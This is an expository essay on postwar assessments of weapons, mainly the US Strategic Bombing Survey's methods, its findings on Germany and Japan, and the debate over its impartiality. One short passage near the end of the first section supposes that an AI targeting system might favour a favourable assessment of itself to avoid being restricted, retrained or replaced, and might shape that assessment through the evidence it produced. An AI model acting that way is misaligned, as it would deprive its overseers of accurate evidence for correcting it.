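# Postwar assessments of weapons' wartime effectiveness and the institutional roles they decided

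## What is a postwar assessment of a weapon, and what can it decide?

A postwar assessment is an organised inquiry, during or after a war, into what a weapon or force achieved. After a war, a government usually has more forces than it can afford in peacetime. It has to choose which to keep, what to buy next, and which organisation will hold which powers, so an obvious question is how each force performed in the war.

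Several of the largest inquiries have dealt with bombing. In 1919 the US Army Air Service sent teams to more than 140 towns that American, British and French aircraft had bombed (*The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey*, Air & Space Forces Association, 2008). In November 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up a far bigger inquiry, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey), first for Germany and later for Japan. After the Gulf War of 1991 the Air Force commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey. *Investigating Oneself* (Gentile, 2000), a US Army officer's study of how the Air Force has evaluated its own wars, reports that the Secretary of the Air Force wanted the Gulf War inquiry to draw conclusions about the service's future organisation, training and force structure.

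Military staffs also check results while the fighting goes on. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual shared by five American services, defines operation assessment as a continuous process that measures how effectively forces are achieving their stated objectives. The process is meant to let a commander adjust the operation under way. A postwar assessment usually comes too late for that. Ministers, legislators and service chiefs use it when they decide institutional roles, which are functions that a government assigns to an organisation or system on a lasting basis, with the authority and money to perform them.

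### Performance, effect and effectiveness

Whether a weapon worked can mean at least three things. Performance is whether the weapon did what its designers and crews meant it to do, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) put as "are we doing things right". Effect is the damage or disruption it caused. Effectiveness is how far that damage or disruption advanced the aim of the war.

Performance is the easiest of these to measure, but it can be worse in combat than in practice. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces trained a limited number of crews to bomb very accurately on practice ranges. Over Europe, where cloud, smoke, fighters and anti-aircraft guns interfered, only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. That figure comes from the Survey's summary report on the European war, reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing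 Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987).

The same report gives an example of damage that did not matter much. In 1943 plants around Schweinfurt, in Bavaria, made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which German war production could not do without. On 17 August, 200 American bombers attacked the town and severely damaged the plants. September output was 35% of the pre-raid level. A second attack on 14 October again did severe damage. The Americans lost 36 of the 200 aircraft in August and 62 of 228 in October, and they did not return for four months.

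During the pause, the German government appointed an official with unlimited priority for men and materials, dispersed the industry, redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing and drew on large stocks. Repair was easier because the machines had survived much better than the buildings. Despite further attacks, output was back at its old level by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks as a whole had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

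Wartime economists called what protected Germany here "depth" and "cushion". As the Air & Space Forces Association explains them, depth was the time before the enemy would feel a shortage of tanks or fighters, and cushion was the capacity of the enemy's forces to absorb losses from any one industry. Synthetic oil had much less of either. German workers had the plant at Leuna partly running about ten days after the first raid in May 1944, a repair as impressive as the one at Schweinfurt. But bombers attacked Leuna 22 times in all, and the plant averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Losses across the oil industry also affected the fighting. The Air University Press reprint describes 1,200 German tanks massed on the Vistula early in 1945 that ran short of gasoline, could not move and fell to the Russian advance.

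Bomb damage sometimes has unexpected effects. A former member of the Survey recalls, in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), that the great British raids on Hamburg eased the city's labour shortage, because people who had worked in banks, shops and restaurants became available to the shipyards. The attacks on German aircraft factories, by contrast, hurt the German air force more than production figures alone would show. Aircraft output soon rose above its earlier level, but the American fighters escorting the raids had orders to seek out German fighters, and the German air force lost so many planes and experienced pilots that it never again seriously threatened Allied control of the air.

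### What would have happened otherwise

Every claim about effectiveness depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been done differently. A raid's effect on a factory's output is what the factory would have produced without the raid minus what it did produce. An inspector can look up the actual output in a ledger but can only estimate what it would have been without the raid.

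German acceptances of the Me 109, the standard single-engine fighter, fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December, during a series of attacks on the plants. According to the Survey, part of the drop came from Germany's decision to disperse production in response to the bombing, and part from bad weather, which reduced acceptance flights. The Survey could not determine how large the weather's share was.

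Rising output is hard to interpret for the same reason. Total German war production kept growing under the British city raids, but the Survey's staff recognised that this proved little, since it might have grown faster without them. They therefore traced production and trade in ten bombed cities and found a moderate setback after a raid, then substantial recovery within a few weeks. Comparing a city just before and after a raid is a reasonable way to estimate the raid's effect when little else has changed. But from the autumn of 1944, so many things were pushing German production towards collapse that the Survey declared it impossible to isolate what the later city raids had contributed, though it had no doubt that the contribution was significant.

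The boldest counterfactuals concern the end of a war. The Survey's Pacific report gave the opinion that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet declaration of war or any plan to invade. The Air & Space Forces Association objects that the team had a theory but "no data to prove it". Inspecting bombed factories could not have settled the question, because the claim was about what a government would have chosen in circumstances that never arose. The 2026 manual from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center addresses a more modest version of this problem, advising staffs to ask what caused or prevented success and to be cautious about bias when they attribute causes.

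A decision about roles requires two further comparisons. The first is with other uses of the same resources. The United States put 35% of its war production into its air forces, so even if they contributed greatly to victory, ships, tanks or different targets might have contributed more. The second is with the next war. A government that assigns a role based on past performance is predicting that the weapon will still be effective, but the Survey warned in its report against assuming that what had been effective in Europe would be effective in other conditions.

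### The evidence and who controls it

The first body of evidence is the assessed force's own records of sorties, bomb tonnage and crews' reports. These are a good guide to how much effort the force made but a much weaker guide to what it achieved, partly because, as Gentile explains, an aircrew spends little time over a target and sees it from far away.

In the Second World War, photo-interpreters worked with industrial engineers to judge from photographs what a raid had done to a plant. This was an early form of battle damage assessment, the estimate that staffs usually make soon after a strike. The attacker generally owns the cameras and employs the interpreters. Photographs also show a roof better than the machines underneath it, which mattered a great deal at Schweinfurt.

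Enemy records can settle questions that photographs leave open, such as how much a plant produced the month after an attack. The enemy controls these records until its defeat and can hide, burn or falsify them. After that, whichever army holds the ground controls them, and the Survey could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory. Captured figures also need checking. German fighter acceptances peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, but only a minority of the planes appeared in combat. The Survey never determined what happened to the rest and acknowledged that some might have existed only in inflated statistics.

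Interrogation fills gaps in the written records, but the captor chooses the questions, and the prisoner may shape his answers to protect his reputation or to prepare for a trial. Almost every German manufacturer, production official and air general whom the Survey questioned claimed to have been appalled by Hitler's order to turn the Me 262 jet fighter into a fighter-bomber, which they could safely say by 1945. Repeated questioning may also change a prisoner's account. Hermann Goering, the head of the German air force, told his interrogators, "The more I have been asked about these things, the clearer they become."

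Inspecting the site requires access, which has often depended on occupying the country. The Survey's teams followed the Allied armies into Germany so closely that four members died. American forces did not occupy Iraq in 1991, and the Gulf War Air Power Survey did most of its work in offices near Washington.

Independent checking matters most for all these sources. In a ground check, people who did not make the original claim inspect struck sites, examine enemy records or interview witnesses. An air force that re-examines its own photographs, however carefully, has not performed a ground check.

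### How a weapon or force gets a role

A favourable assessment takes effect only when someone turns it into an institutional role. A legislature can do this by statute, as Congress did in the National Security Act of 1947, which made the Army Air Forces into the independent United States Air Force. Without legislation, the services can negotiate their roles among themselves, as the American chiefs of staff did with the Secretary of Defense at Key West, Florida, in March 1948.

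Budgets can assign roles without a change in the law. According to Gentile, the Air Force received a larger share of the defence budget than the Army or the Navy during the 1950s, and most of its share went to Strategic Air Command, its nuclear bombing force. In the United States, a weapon is fairly secure once it becomes a program of record, a defence programme with its own continuing place in the budget, because its opponents then have to argue for removing it.

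Doctrine, the official teaching on how forces should fight, takes effect more slowly. It governs what officers train for and which weapons they request. The nuclear mission so dominated Air Force doctrine in those years that even Tactical Air Command, a separate combat command, tried to get a role in that mission.

Often a weapon's role continues without anyone deciding that it should. When the Korean War ended, members of the Air Staff thought another inquiry like the Survey was unnecessary, since most of the bombing in Korea had been "tactical interdiction", attacks on supplies and movement behind the front. The Air Force made a smaller study of its support for ground troops and kept preparing for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Unlike a statute, which has to pass through hearings where opponents can attack the evidence, a role can continue without anyone presenting evidence for it.

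### Causing a decision and justifying one

An assessment causes a decision if different findings would have led to a different decision. It justifies a decision if the people responsible had already decided and used the findings to defend their choice. The two are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because in both cases the decision comes after the report and its supporters quote the report.

Dates can help distinguish an assessment that caused a decision from one that justified it, though not always. The American bombing survey after the First World War concluded that bombardment should be the central mission of an entire air force, but an independent air force was not created until 1947, too late for the report to have directly caused it. The larger Survey after the Second World War came much closer to that decision, so its role is harder to judge. Gentile argues that air officers already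 wanted an independent service, shaped the questions the Survey would answer, and then used its reports to justify their position. The Navy also used the reports, to argue the opposite side. Since both rivals could draw on the same findings, the reports served at least partly as justification.

A report that only justifies the decision of a general who had wanted an independent air force for twenty years can still persuade a senator with no fixed view to vote for one. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, expected the Survey to become "the foundation of our future national policy" on air power, which suggests that he thought it would persuade people outside his own service. We therefore have to ask separately, for each person or body that had a say, whether the report caused their decision or only justified it.

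An error in the assessment matters more if the findings caused the decision than if they only justified it. In the first case, the error may have led officials to give a force the wrong role. In the second, they would have made the same decision even if an accurate report had supported it less well.

### When the weapon has an interest in the result

Armed forces now use AI systems to help find targets and plan strikes, and governments will have to decide which of these functions the systems should keep. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not malfunction visibly, and it may perform well as long as its aims and its users' aims call for the same behaviour.

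Suppose an AI system had a command or targeting role during a war. A postwar assessment of its performance would help its owners decide whether to keep it in that role or to restrict, retrain or replace it. Most aims are easier to pursue with authority, so the system could have a reason to prefer a favourable assessment whatever its aims were. American air officers in 1945 also had an interest in how their bombing was assessed, but they had not written the production ledgers at Schweinfurt. An AI system that logs its own decisions, interprets the imagery and estimates the damage would have produced much of the evidence before any inquiry began.

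## How did the United States Strategic Bombing Survey work, and what did it find?

Secretary of War Stimson established the Survey on 3 November 1944, on a directive from President Roosevelt, while Allied bombers were still attacking Germany. According to the foreword to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), the Survey was meant to give commanders findings from Germany that they could apply against Japan, and to give the government a basis for evaluating air power, planning the future armed forces and setting economic policy for national defence. The preface to the Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* adds that the air offensive made up a good part of the war's cost and that the public deserved an accounting. Heavy bombers alone cost $9.2 billion, about 5% of American spending on armaments during the war, according to Air & Space Forces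 Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe*.

The Survey had places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its chairman was Franklin D'Olier, an insurance executive, and its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the psychologist Rensis Likert and Paul Nitze, later a senior defence official. The Survey split its work among divisions. The Aircraft Division wrote reports on single factories, such as the Junkers works at Dessau and the Messerschmitt works at Augsburg (listed online in ibiblio's *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports*). The Morale Division studied civilians, and the Overall Economic Effects Division covered the whole economy in *The effects of strategic bombing on the German war economy* (1945). The Survey produced about two hundred detailed reports on Germany, and on 30 September 1945 it issued a summary of about forty pages, which Air University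 Press later reprinted.

### From a bombed plant to a production record

Survey teams began each investigation by trying to reach the plant before its records disappeared. The Survey had its headquarters in London but opened forward offices in Germany as soon as the Allied armies had advanced. The teams rarely found records where they should have been. They found them instead in safe-deposit vaults, private houses, barns, caves, a hen house and, on two occasions, coffins.

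The team then questioned the managers, who could say why output had fallen or how many men had worked on the repairs. The investigators checked the accounts and the interviews against each other, then compared output before and after each raid.

The Survey could reconstruct what followed each attack on Leuna, for example, from the plant's records and officials. Leuna was the largest of the synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal.

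| Attacks on Leuna | What followed |
|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | Production stopped, then partly resumed after about 10 days |
| 28 May | Partly resumed on 3 June; 75% of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | Restarted after 2 days; 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | Restarted after 3 days; 35% on 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five more by 7 October | Closed until 14 October; 28% on 20 November, despite a small raid on 2 November |
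| Six heavy attacks in November and December | 15% in January 1945 |

The longer record shows that each recovery at the Leuna plant reached a lower level than the one before. An investigator who had compared output only before the May raids and in early July would have concluded that the plant had mostly recovered. The attackers flew 6,552 bomber sorties against Leuna and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it over about a year.

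The Survey had records from German steel producers, whom the government had required to report how much output they lost and what caused each loss. According to these records, steel production in the Ruhr fell by about 10% during the British attacks of 1943, and air-raid alerts, which stopped work, reduced output more than the damage did. The Survey also found secret minutes of a meeting at which officials discussed a *New York Times* report that bombing had cut Ruhr production by 50%. Hitler ordered them not to contradict it, because he wanted to create that impression.

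The Survey sometimes rejected German figures. Official German statistics put the number of people killed by air attack between January 1943 and January 1945 at 250,253. The Survey checked these statistics against the records of individual cities, judged them too low, and estimated at least 305,000 deaths for the whole war.

### The questioning of Albert Speer

The Survey's best-placed witness was Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister from early 1942. His evidence consisted of what he told his captors in 1945 and what he had written to Hitler during the war, and the two are not equally reliable.

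Speer told the interrogators that after the British raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943, which destroyed about a third of the city's houses, he had warned Hitler that continued attacks of this kind might bring the war to a rapid end. His warning is good evidence of what German leaders feared in 1943, but the forecast turned out to be wrong. The British went on to destroy one large city after another, and German war production still kept rising until the second half of 1944.

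The letters to Hitler are stronger evidence, because Speer wrote them before he knew who would win or who would question him. On 30 June 1944 he reported that by 22 June the attacks had raised losses of aviation gasoline to 90%. He was seeking priority for repairs and so had some reason to stress his losses, but the plants' own figures largely support him. Synthetic production of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July, a drop of 83%. On 15 March 1945 he told Hitler that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks.

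Speer was less reliable about his own achievements. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the economic historian Adam Tooze describes the "armaments miracle" as a propaganda story in which Speer's ministry rescued one industry after another by rationalising it. Tooze finds it inexplicable that Allied interrogators took the story at face value. The Survey's summary credits Speer with removing the worst inefficiencies, but it treats the great increase in output under him mainly as a sign of how little of its capacity Germany had used before.

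### Why German output rose under the bombs

Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, about half of them inside Germany. They destroyed or heavily damaged 3.6 million dwellings, a fifth of the total, and left 7.5 million people homeless. The Americans and the British each lost more than 79,000 airmen. Yet German armament production tripled under Speer, according to the Survey's figures in the Air University Press reprint. The German air force accepted 8,295 aircraft in 1939, 15,596 in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944, even though early that year the Allies had hit every aircraft plant they knew of. Production of tanks and other armoured vehicles peaked at 1,854 in December 1944.

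One reason is that most of the bombs fell late. The British air force dropped 16,000 tons in 1940 and 676,000 in 1944. Allied aircraft dropped more than three times as many tons on Germany in the second half of 1944 as in all of 1943. Many of these bombs also missed. American accuracy against precision targets peaked only in February 1945, when 70% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

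The Survey's main explanation was that Germany had prepared for a short war. In September 1941 Hitler was so sure of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in arms production. German output in 1940 and 1941 was generally below Britain's. Much of German industry ran only one shift throughout the war, and it employed fewer women than it had in the First World War. Households and shops had large stocks of goods. When bombs wrecked a machine, a factory could often use an idle one instead.

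Bombing could limit production even where output rose, as it did in the tank industry. The industry made 14,000 vehicles between October 1943 and July 1944, the period of the first attacks on its plants. The Survey estimated from production schedules that it would have made several hundred more without the attacks.

### Depth and cushion

The economists' terms for such reserves, "depth" and "cushion", came out of target planning. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, explains that the airmen needed economists because strategic bombing was meant to reduce an enemy's ability to wage war, and its planners had to analyse where that ability came from. In London this work fell largely to the Economic Objectives Unit, a small group of American civilians that advised the air staffs from September 1942. Walt Rostow, one of its members, recalls in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*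 that both terms became part of the common vocabulary of air intelligence.

The unit estimated depth, the delay before a loss of production affects the front, by dividing the number of weapons in service by the number lost each month. It called the result the turnover time, which is how long the force would last without replacements. These were its figures for Germany in April 1943.

| Armament | First-line strength | Monthly production | Monthly losses | Turnover time |
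|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 650 | 3 months |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 550 | 550 | 4 months |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 months |
| Submarines | 300 | 22 | 6 | 50 months |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 50 months |

The unit then estimated that if Germany stopped making ball bearings altogether, its fighter strength would take five months to fall by half and its tank strength nine. At the rates in the table, Germany would lose half its fighters in about a month and a half and half its tanks in five months. Stocks and goods already passing through the factories accounted for the other three and a half to four months. An attack on bearings therefore had to start long before the invasion of France to help the troops who landed. Rostow claims only that the numbers were of the right order of magnitude.

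Cushion, the capacity to absorb a loss, can be idle machines, stocks, substitute materials or civilian consumption that the government can cut. Nitrogen is the Survey's clearest example, because Germany needed it for both explosives and fertiliser. In the crop year 1943–44, farmers received 54% of the supply. Bombing the synthetic oil plants, which also made nitrogen, helped cut monthly nitrogen output from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. At first this hardly affected the armed forces, because the government cut agriculture's supply instead. It planned to give farmers 25% of the next year's supply and later gave them nothing. By the end of 1944 there was little left to divert from farmers, and munitions plants were adding rock salt to the explosive in shells to make it go further.

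These ideas help explain the failure against ball bearings, which Rostow's unit had considered the most economical way to damage German arms production as a whole. The planners had allowed for stocks, but Germany had other cushions, such as substitute bearings. The size of the attack also mattered. Schweinfurt received about 12,000 tons of bombs across all the raids, a third less than Leuna alone. The Survey noted that a target which gave poor results in 1943 might have given far better ones in 1944 because the attack would have been much heavier. We therefore cannot tell from these two cases alone how much of the difference in results came from the choice of target.

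### Oil, transport and cities

The Economic Objectives Unit argued for bombing oil targets in a draft plan of 28 February 1944. It estimated that German stocks would last for only several months of military operations, and that 54 plants and refineries supplied over 90% of Axis output. Rostow had an obvious interest in showing that his unit was right, but German records support its estimate. From May 1944 Germany used more oil than it produced, and its stocks were almost gone within six months. Monthly output from the synthetic plants fell from 316,000 tons before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, although as many as 350,000 men were working on repairs and new sites.

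The fuel shortage soon affected German forces at the front. Manufacturers cut the final running-in of aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour, and the air force cut pilot training again. When the German army attacked in the Ardennes in December 1944, it had too little fuel for the operation and was counting on capturing Allied supplies. Bombing caused only part of the shortage, since the Soviet army had occupied the Romanian oilfields in August.

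The Survey rated the attacks on railways and canals even more highly, calling them "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in the week ending 19 August 1944. After heavy attacks in September and October, the weekly figure fell to 700,000, then to 550,000 shortly before Christmas and 214,000 by early March 1945. Total industrial output held up fairly well through November, but from December it fell sharply in nearly every industry.

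Much of this was due to coal, which made up about 40% of rail freight and powered most of the economy. The railway division around Essen, where most of the Ruhr's coal traffic originated, provided 21,400 coal cars a day at the start of 1944. By January 1945 the Ruhr was down to 9,000 a day, and in February almost no coal left the district. Once trains stopped, even a factory with intact machines and plenty of workers could come to a halt. The Allied advance also reduced production. German-controlled steel output fell from 2.57 million tons in July 1944 to 1 million in December, and the Survey attributed about a third of that fall to lost territory.

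The Allies had decided against attacking Germany's electric power system, partly because they believed that Germany could switch current between regions to make up for losses. The Survey learned otherwise from German officials and the secret minutes of their planning committee. Supplies had been precarious since the start of the war, and officials had worried that the Allies would find out. The Survey calculated that destroying 45 large generating stations would have removed almost 40% of the country's capacity, and it concluded that an early attack would have seriously damaged war production. This is plausible, but nobody had tested how quickly the Germans could have repaired the stations under bombing.

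The comparison of ten cities had shown that city raids did little lasting harm to production before the autumn of 1944. Most factories stood on the edges of cities, while the bombs fell mainly on the centres. The raids were also meant to break the will of the population, and the Survey investigated this too. According to the preface of the Survey's morale report on Germany, the Morale Division wanted to know how bombing had affected civilians' willingness and capacity to support the war effort.

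The Survey's staff interviewed a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany and found that the raids had greatly lowered morale. People had lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and the Survey believed they would have voted to leave the war long before the surrender if they had been free to do so. But most kept going to work, and only late in the war did absenteeism rise and productivity fall somewhat. These attendance records are a useful check on the interviews, because Germans talking to the army that had just defeated them may have exaggerated their earlier doubts. The Survey concluded that discontent in a police state was a long way from opposition.

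### The verdict of "decisive"

The European summary concludes that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe." This covers far more than strategic bombing, since the next paragraph also includes the defeat of the German air force, the campaign against submarines, the support of ground troops and the success of the invasion. A reader could accept all of this and still believe that bombing cities or ball-bearing plants had been a poor use of aircraft.

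The Survey also used the word "decisive" loosely. It called the attack on transport decisive because the attack broke the economy, but said the steel shortage was not decisive because the whole economy collapsed before a lack of steel could stop the army. The summary does not claim that air power won the war alone. It says that the full effects of the economic collapse had not reached the front when Allied troops overran the German lines, and that the German armies would have had to stop effective fighting within a few months. That is another counterfactual. The figures for oil, coal and rail traffic support it, but we cannot tell from them how long the troops would have held out.

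One can therefore accept both the verdict and the disappointing findings. In 1943 the bombers were too few, most industries had slack to absorb losses, and the attackers did not return often enough. From mid-1944 far more bombers, protected by long-range fighters, repeatedly attacked industries on which all the others depended. The later dispute over the Survey's bias is partly about whether one word could fairly summarise both periods.

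### The study of Japan

On 15 August 1945, the day Japan announced its surrender, President Truman asked the Survey for a similar study of the war against Japan. He wanted it to cover all types of air attack, so the Survey examined the Navy's carrier aircraft along with the Army's bombers. The military staff was 60% Army and 40% Navy. The Survey set up its headquarters in Tokyo, with branches in Nagoya, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

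The evidence in Japan differed from that in Germany. The Survey could question many of the Japanese ministers and commanders who had decided to end the war, whereas in Germany Hitler was dead. It could also inspect the damage from two atomic bombs. It had to separate the effects of bombing from those of a blockade that had begun years earlier. The blockade mattered because Japan imported most of its oil, all the bauxite for its aluminium and much of the ore for its steel.

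To measure the blockade, the investigators tried to trace every merchant ship of over 500 tons, recording when and where it had been hit and by what. Their sources sometimes conflicted, but a joint Army and Navy committee had tentatively reached similar results. Japan had begun the war with about 6 million tons of shipping and added 4.1 million. Of this, 8.9 million tons had been sunk or put out of action by the end of the war. Submarines accounted for 54.7% of the losses, carrier aircraft for 16.3%, the Army's land-based aircraft for 10.2%, mines for 9.3% and the land-based aircraft of the Navy and Marines for 4.3%. Army B-29 heavy bombers had laid most of the mines. The Survey estimated that even if Japanese cities and factories had not been bombed, the loss of imports would have cut war production to 40 to 50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945.

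The bombing of Japan's home islands was shorter than the campaign against Germany and much more concentrated. Before March 1945 the B-29s flew at about 30,000 feet, and less than 10% of their bombs hit the target areas. On 9 March the bombers attacked Tokyo at night with incendiaries, as part of a new programme of raids from an average of 7,000 feet. They burned 15 square miles of the city and caused about 185,000 of the 806,000 civilian casualties that the Survey estimated for the whole air campaign. Allied aircraft dropped a total of 160,800 tons of bombs on Japan, about an eighth of the tonnage dropped on Germany. They destroyed about 40% of the built-up area of 66 cities and killed some 330,000 people.

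To measure the bombing's effect on industry, the Survey examined plants with more than 50 workers in 39 cities. By July 1945, directly damaged plants were producing 27% of their 1944 peak, undamaged plants 54%, and all the plants together 35%. The undamaged plants had also lost imports and skilled workers, so their output roughly showed what would have happened without the raids. The Survey took the gap between 54% and 35% as a conservative measure of the bombing's effect. The bombing had also hurt undamaged plants, for example by keeping workers at home, and the Survey thought this at least balanced any labour and materials they had gained from damaged ones.

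This was better than comparing output before and after a raid, because the blockade was already reducing production everywhere. It was still imperfect, because the bombers chose their targets and the plants they hit may already have been struggling more than the ones they left alone. Aircraft-engine plants, for instance, were an early priority and were already short of special steels.

Much of the damage was redundant. Bombers had wrecked refineries that had no oil and aluminium plants that had no bauxite, so in the Survey's words the economy was "being destroyed twice over". The Survey thought railways would have been a better target. It estimated that about 650 B-29 sorties carrying 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut the network into five zones and stopped most movement of coal and food. The bombers had dropped twenty times that tonnage on cities. Nobody tested the estimate, because the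 railway attack was only beginning when the war ended.

The Survey spent much of its time in Japan studying the two atomic bombs. It estimated that 60,000 to 70,000 people died in Hiroshima and that about 40,000 were killed or missing in Nagasaki. Doing the same damage with conventional bombs would have taken 220 B-29s at Hiroshima and 125 at Nagasaki. But the large factories on the outskirts of Hiroshima, which accounted for 74% of the city's industrial production, were almost unharmed, and the Survey thought they could have resumed nearly normal production within 30 days. Trains were running through the city again after two days.

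Japanese morale was falling well before August 1945. In the Survey's interviews, the share of people who said they had doubted victory rose from 2% in June 1944 to 19% in March 1945 and 68% just before the surrender. Over half of the doubters gave conventional air attack as the main reason. But a small group of ministers, military chiefs and court officials, not the public, decided when Japan would surrender, so the Survey also reconstructed their discussions.

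### The early-surrender statement

The most quoted passage in the Survey's Pacific report follows its account of these discussions. Citing its investigation and the testimony of surviving Japanese leaders, the Survey gave its opinion that Japan would have surrendered "certainly prior to 31 December 1945, and in all probability ...". It believed Japan would have done so "even if the atomic bombs had not been dropped", even without the Soviet declaration of war, and "even if no invasion had been planned or contemplated". The earlier date mattered because American forces were preparing to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of the main islands, in November.

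The statement about Japan's surrender assumes that the Americans would have continued the blockade and conventional bombing. The bombing would also have grown much heavier. Monthly B-29 tonnage had risen from 13,800 in March to 42,700 in July, and the plan was to reach 115,000.

The Survey had good evidence that some Japanese leaders wanted peace before August. In May, the Supreme War Direction Council, an inner cabinet of six, had begun discussing how to end the war. On 20 June the Emperor told its members that they needed a plan to end the war at once. When the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in July, all six favoured ending the war, but only three would accept those terms. The Army Minister and the two chiefs of staff insisted on conditions.

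The same account also contains evidence that the Survey was too confident in its dates. The council remained split in the same way after Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war. The Emperor's intervention ended the deadlock, and according to the Survey, the Prime Minister used the fear of further atomic attacks to bring him into the discussion. The atomic bombs therefore seem to have affected at least the timing of the surrender. Without them, the Prime Minister might have found another occasion in the autumn, as the bombing grew heavier and food ran shorter, but the Survey had no direct evidence of when.

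In early June 1945, during consultations on the air war against Japan, Survey members recalled from Germany said that blockade and bombing could force Japan to surrender without an invasion. They reached this view before interviewing any Japanese leaders, which is one reason historians have disputed the Survey's later statement.

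## Was the Survey impartial?

David MacIsaac, who published the first book-length study of the Survey in 1976, accepted the official view that it was objective because civilians had run it. He thought they had done a good job, though he wished they had employed a sceptical historian such as Carl Becker of Cornell University.

Gentile (2001), in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, rejects this view and concludes that a truly impartial report "was never really a possibility". He argues that officers of the Army Air Forces settled the Survey's questions and division of work before the civilian directors arrived, though he does not accuse the Survey of inventing figures. According to the officers' theory of air power, bombers should attack the industries an enemy needs to make war, and should belong to an air force equal to the Army and the Navy. A study that took this theory for granted could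 find that the airmen had picked the wrong targets, but it was unlikely to find that the country should have built fewer bombers.

Phillip Meilinger, a retired Air Force officer, disagrees in his review of *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (Meilinger 2001). He finds it hard to imagine that anyone could have manipulated men like Galbraith, Nitze and the lawyer George Ball into distorting their findings. Most of the Survey's leaders had little or no earlier connection to aviation. He thinks it more likely that they read the documents, questioned the witnesses and reported what they found.

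Meilinger also points out that Gentile does not contest the findings themselves, and that almost nobody else has either. He says this is because nobody has the time, expertise or resources to go back through so much data. But if nobody has rechecked the findings, their having stood for fifty years is little evidence that they are right. *Determining the Effects of the Allied Air Offensive*, an essay that goes through most of the reports, calls the findings "unimpeachable", but a close reading of the reports cannot replace checking the evidence behind them.

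### The Committee of Historians

The airmen had already commissioned one civilian study of bombing and disliked the result. In late 1943 General Arnold asked a committee of prominent historians how Allied bombing was affecting Germany, and whether it could force Germany out of the war in the first three months of 1944. Becker was a member, along with Henry Commager of Columbia and Dumas Malone of Harvard. MacIsaac apparently did not know that Becker had served on the committee when he wrote that the Survey could have used someone like him.

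The historians had about two months and access to secret intelligence, which they did not entirely trust. When an intelligence official presented findings on German morale, Louis Gottschalk of the University of Chicago said that the committee first needed some idea of what counted as a fact and how to measure it. The historians wrote in their January 1944 report that bombing had badly damaged Germany's consumer economy but had not crippled war production. They saw more promise in attacks on morale. But they found no substantial evidence that bombing could defeat Germany early in 1944, and they concluded that its final collapse would require a large invasion.

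General Laurence Kuter, Arnold's chief planner, wanted to send the report back "for filing" so that it would not reach President Roosevelt. He complained that the historians had written about housing, morale and manpower and had paid little attention to the industry behind the German war effort. Arnold did forward the report, but Gentile shows that Arnold's covering letter changed its meaning. The historians had written that after an invasion, Germany would be unable to hold out on the ground or to protect its cities and industries from the air. Arnold kept most of this wording but dropped the invasion, writing that Germany would reach that point "through lack of adequate air defense". This left open the possibility that bombers could win alone.

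The historians were right that the Allies would have to invade, but they were wrong to believe that the German people were already totally mobilised and that the economy had passed its peak. The Survey's findings later contradicted both beliefs. The historians also expected heavier bombing, together with further defeats, to break the German will to resist. Economists who could inspect the factories and their accounts were much better placed to find out how much slack German industry had, so the airmen had a respectable reason for preferring them.

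The airmen recruiting for the Survey looked for people with experience in economic research and industrial data. The Survey's only historian was the officer who wrote its history. Gentile thinks there were no others because of Arnold's "headaches" with the committee. That is plausible, but he infers it mainly from the order of events.

### Who chose the questions

Planning for the Survey began in March 1944, months before D'Olier became chairman. In April Kuter wrote that its report might determine "our entire future air policy", and he asked other parts of the air staff what the Survey should investigate.

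The Economic Objectives Unit, which advised the airmen on targets, suggested studying how long the Germans took to repair damaged plants. It also asked whether the United States had been justified in giving so many resources to air power, but recommended treating this larger question as secondary. Major Thomas Upton, who reviewed the proposals, wanted the Survey to judge how important strategic bombing had been to military operations as a whole. He thought it would be unrealistic to expect the President to appoint a well-known and impartial person to lead a survey with any lesser aim. Colonel Theodore Koenig, who was organising the Survey, preferred "an intensive survey of bombing effects" to a long study of the war and the airmen's part in it. By September he had planned five divisions along those lines.

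An officer had proposed the question that mattered most for peacetime budgets, but his superior had turned it down. The Survey compared types of bombing target with one another but did not systematically compare bombers with ships, tanks or landing craft.

The airmen also refused a joint study with the British. They feared the British would use it to justify bombing whole areas of cities, and General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic air forces in Europe, wanted facts to base American doctrine on. Their fear was reasonable, but the refusal also deprived the Survey of British colleagues who would have had good reason to question American claims about precision bombing.

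Some of the people who had chosen the targets also helped choose the Survey's evaluators. Guido Perera, a Boston lawyer, had served on the Committee of Operations Analysts, which recommended German targets to Arnold. He advised D'Olier on whom to appoint as division heads, mostly suggesting people he had known before the war or on the committee. He also proposed divisions that closely matched the committee's own.

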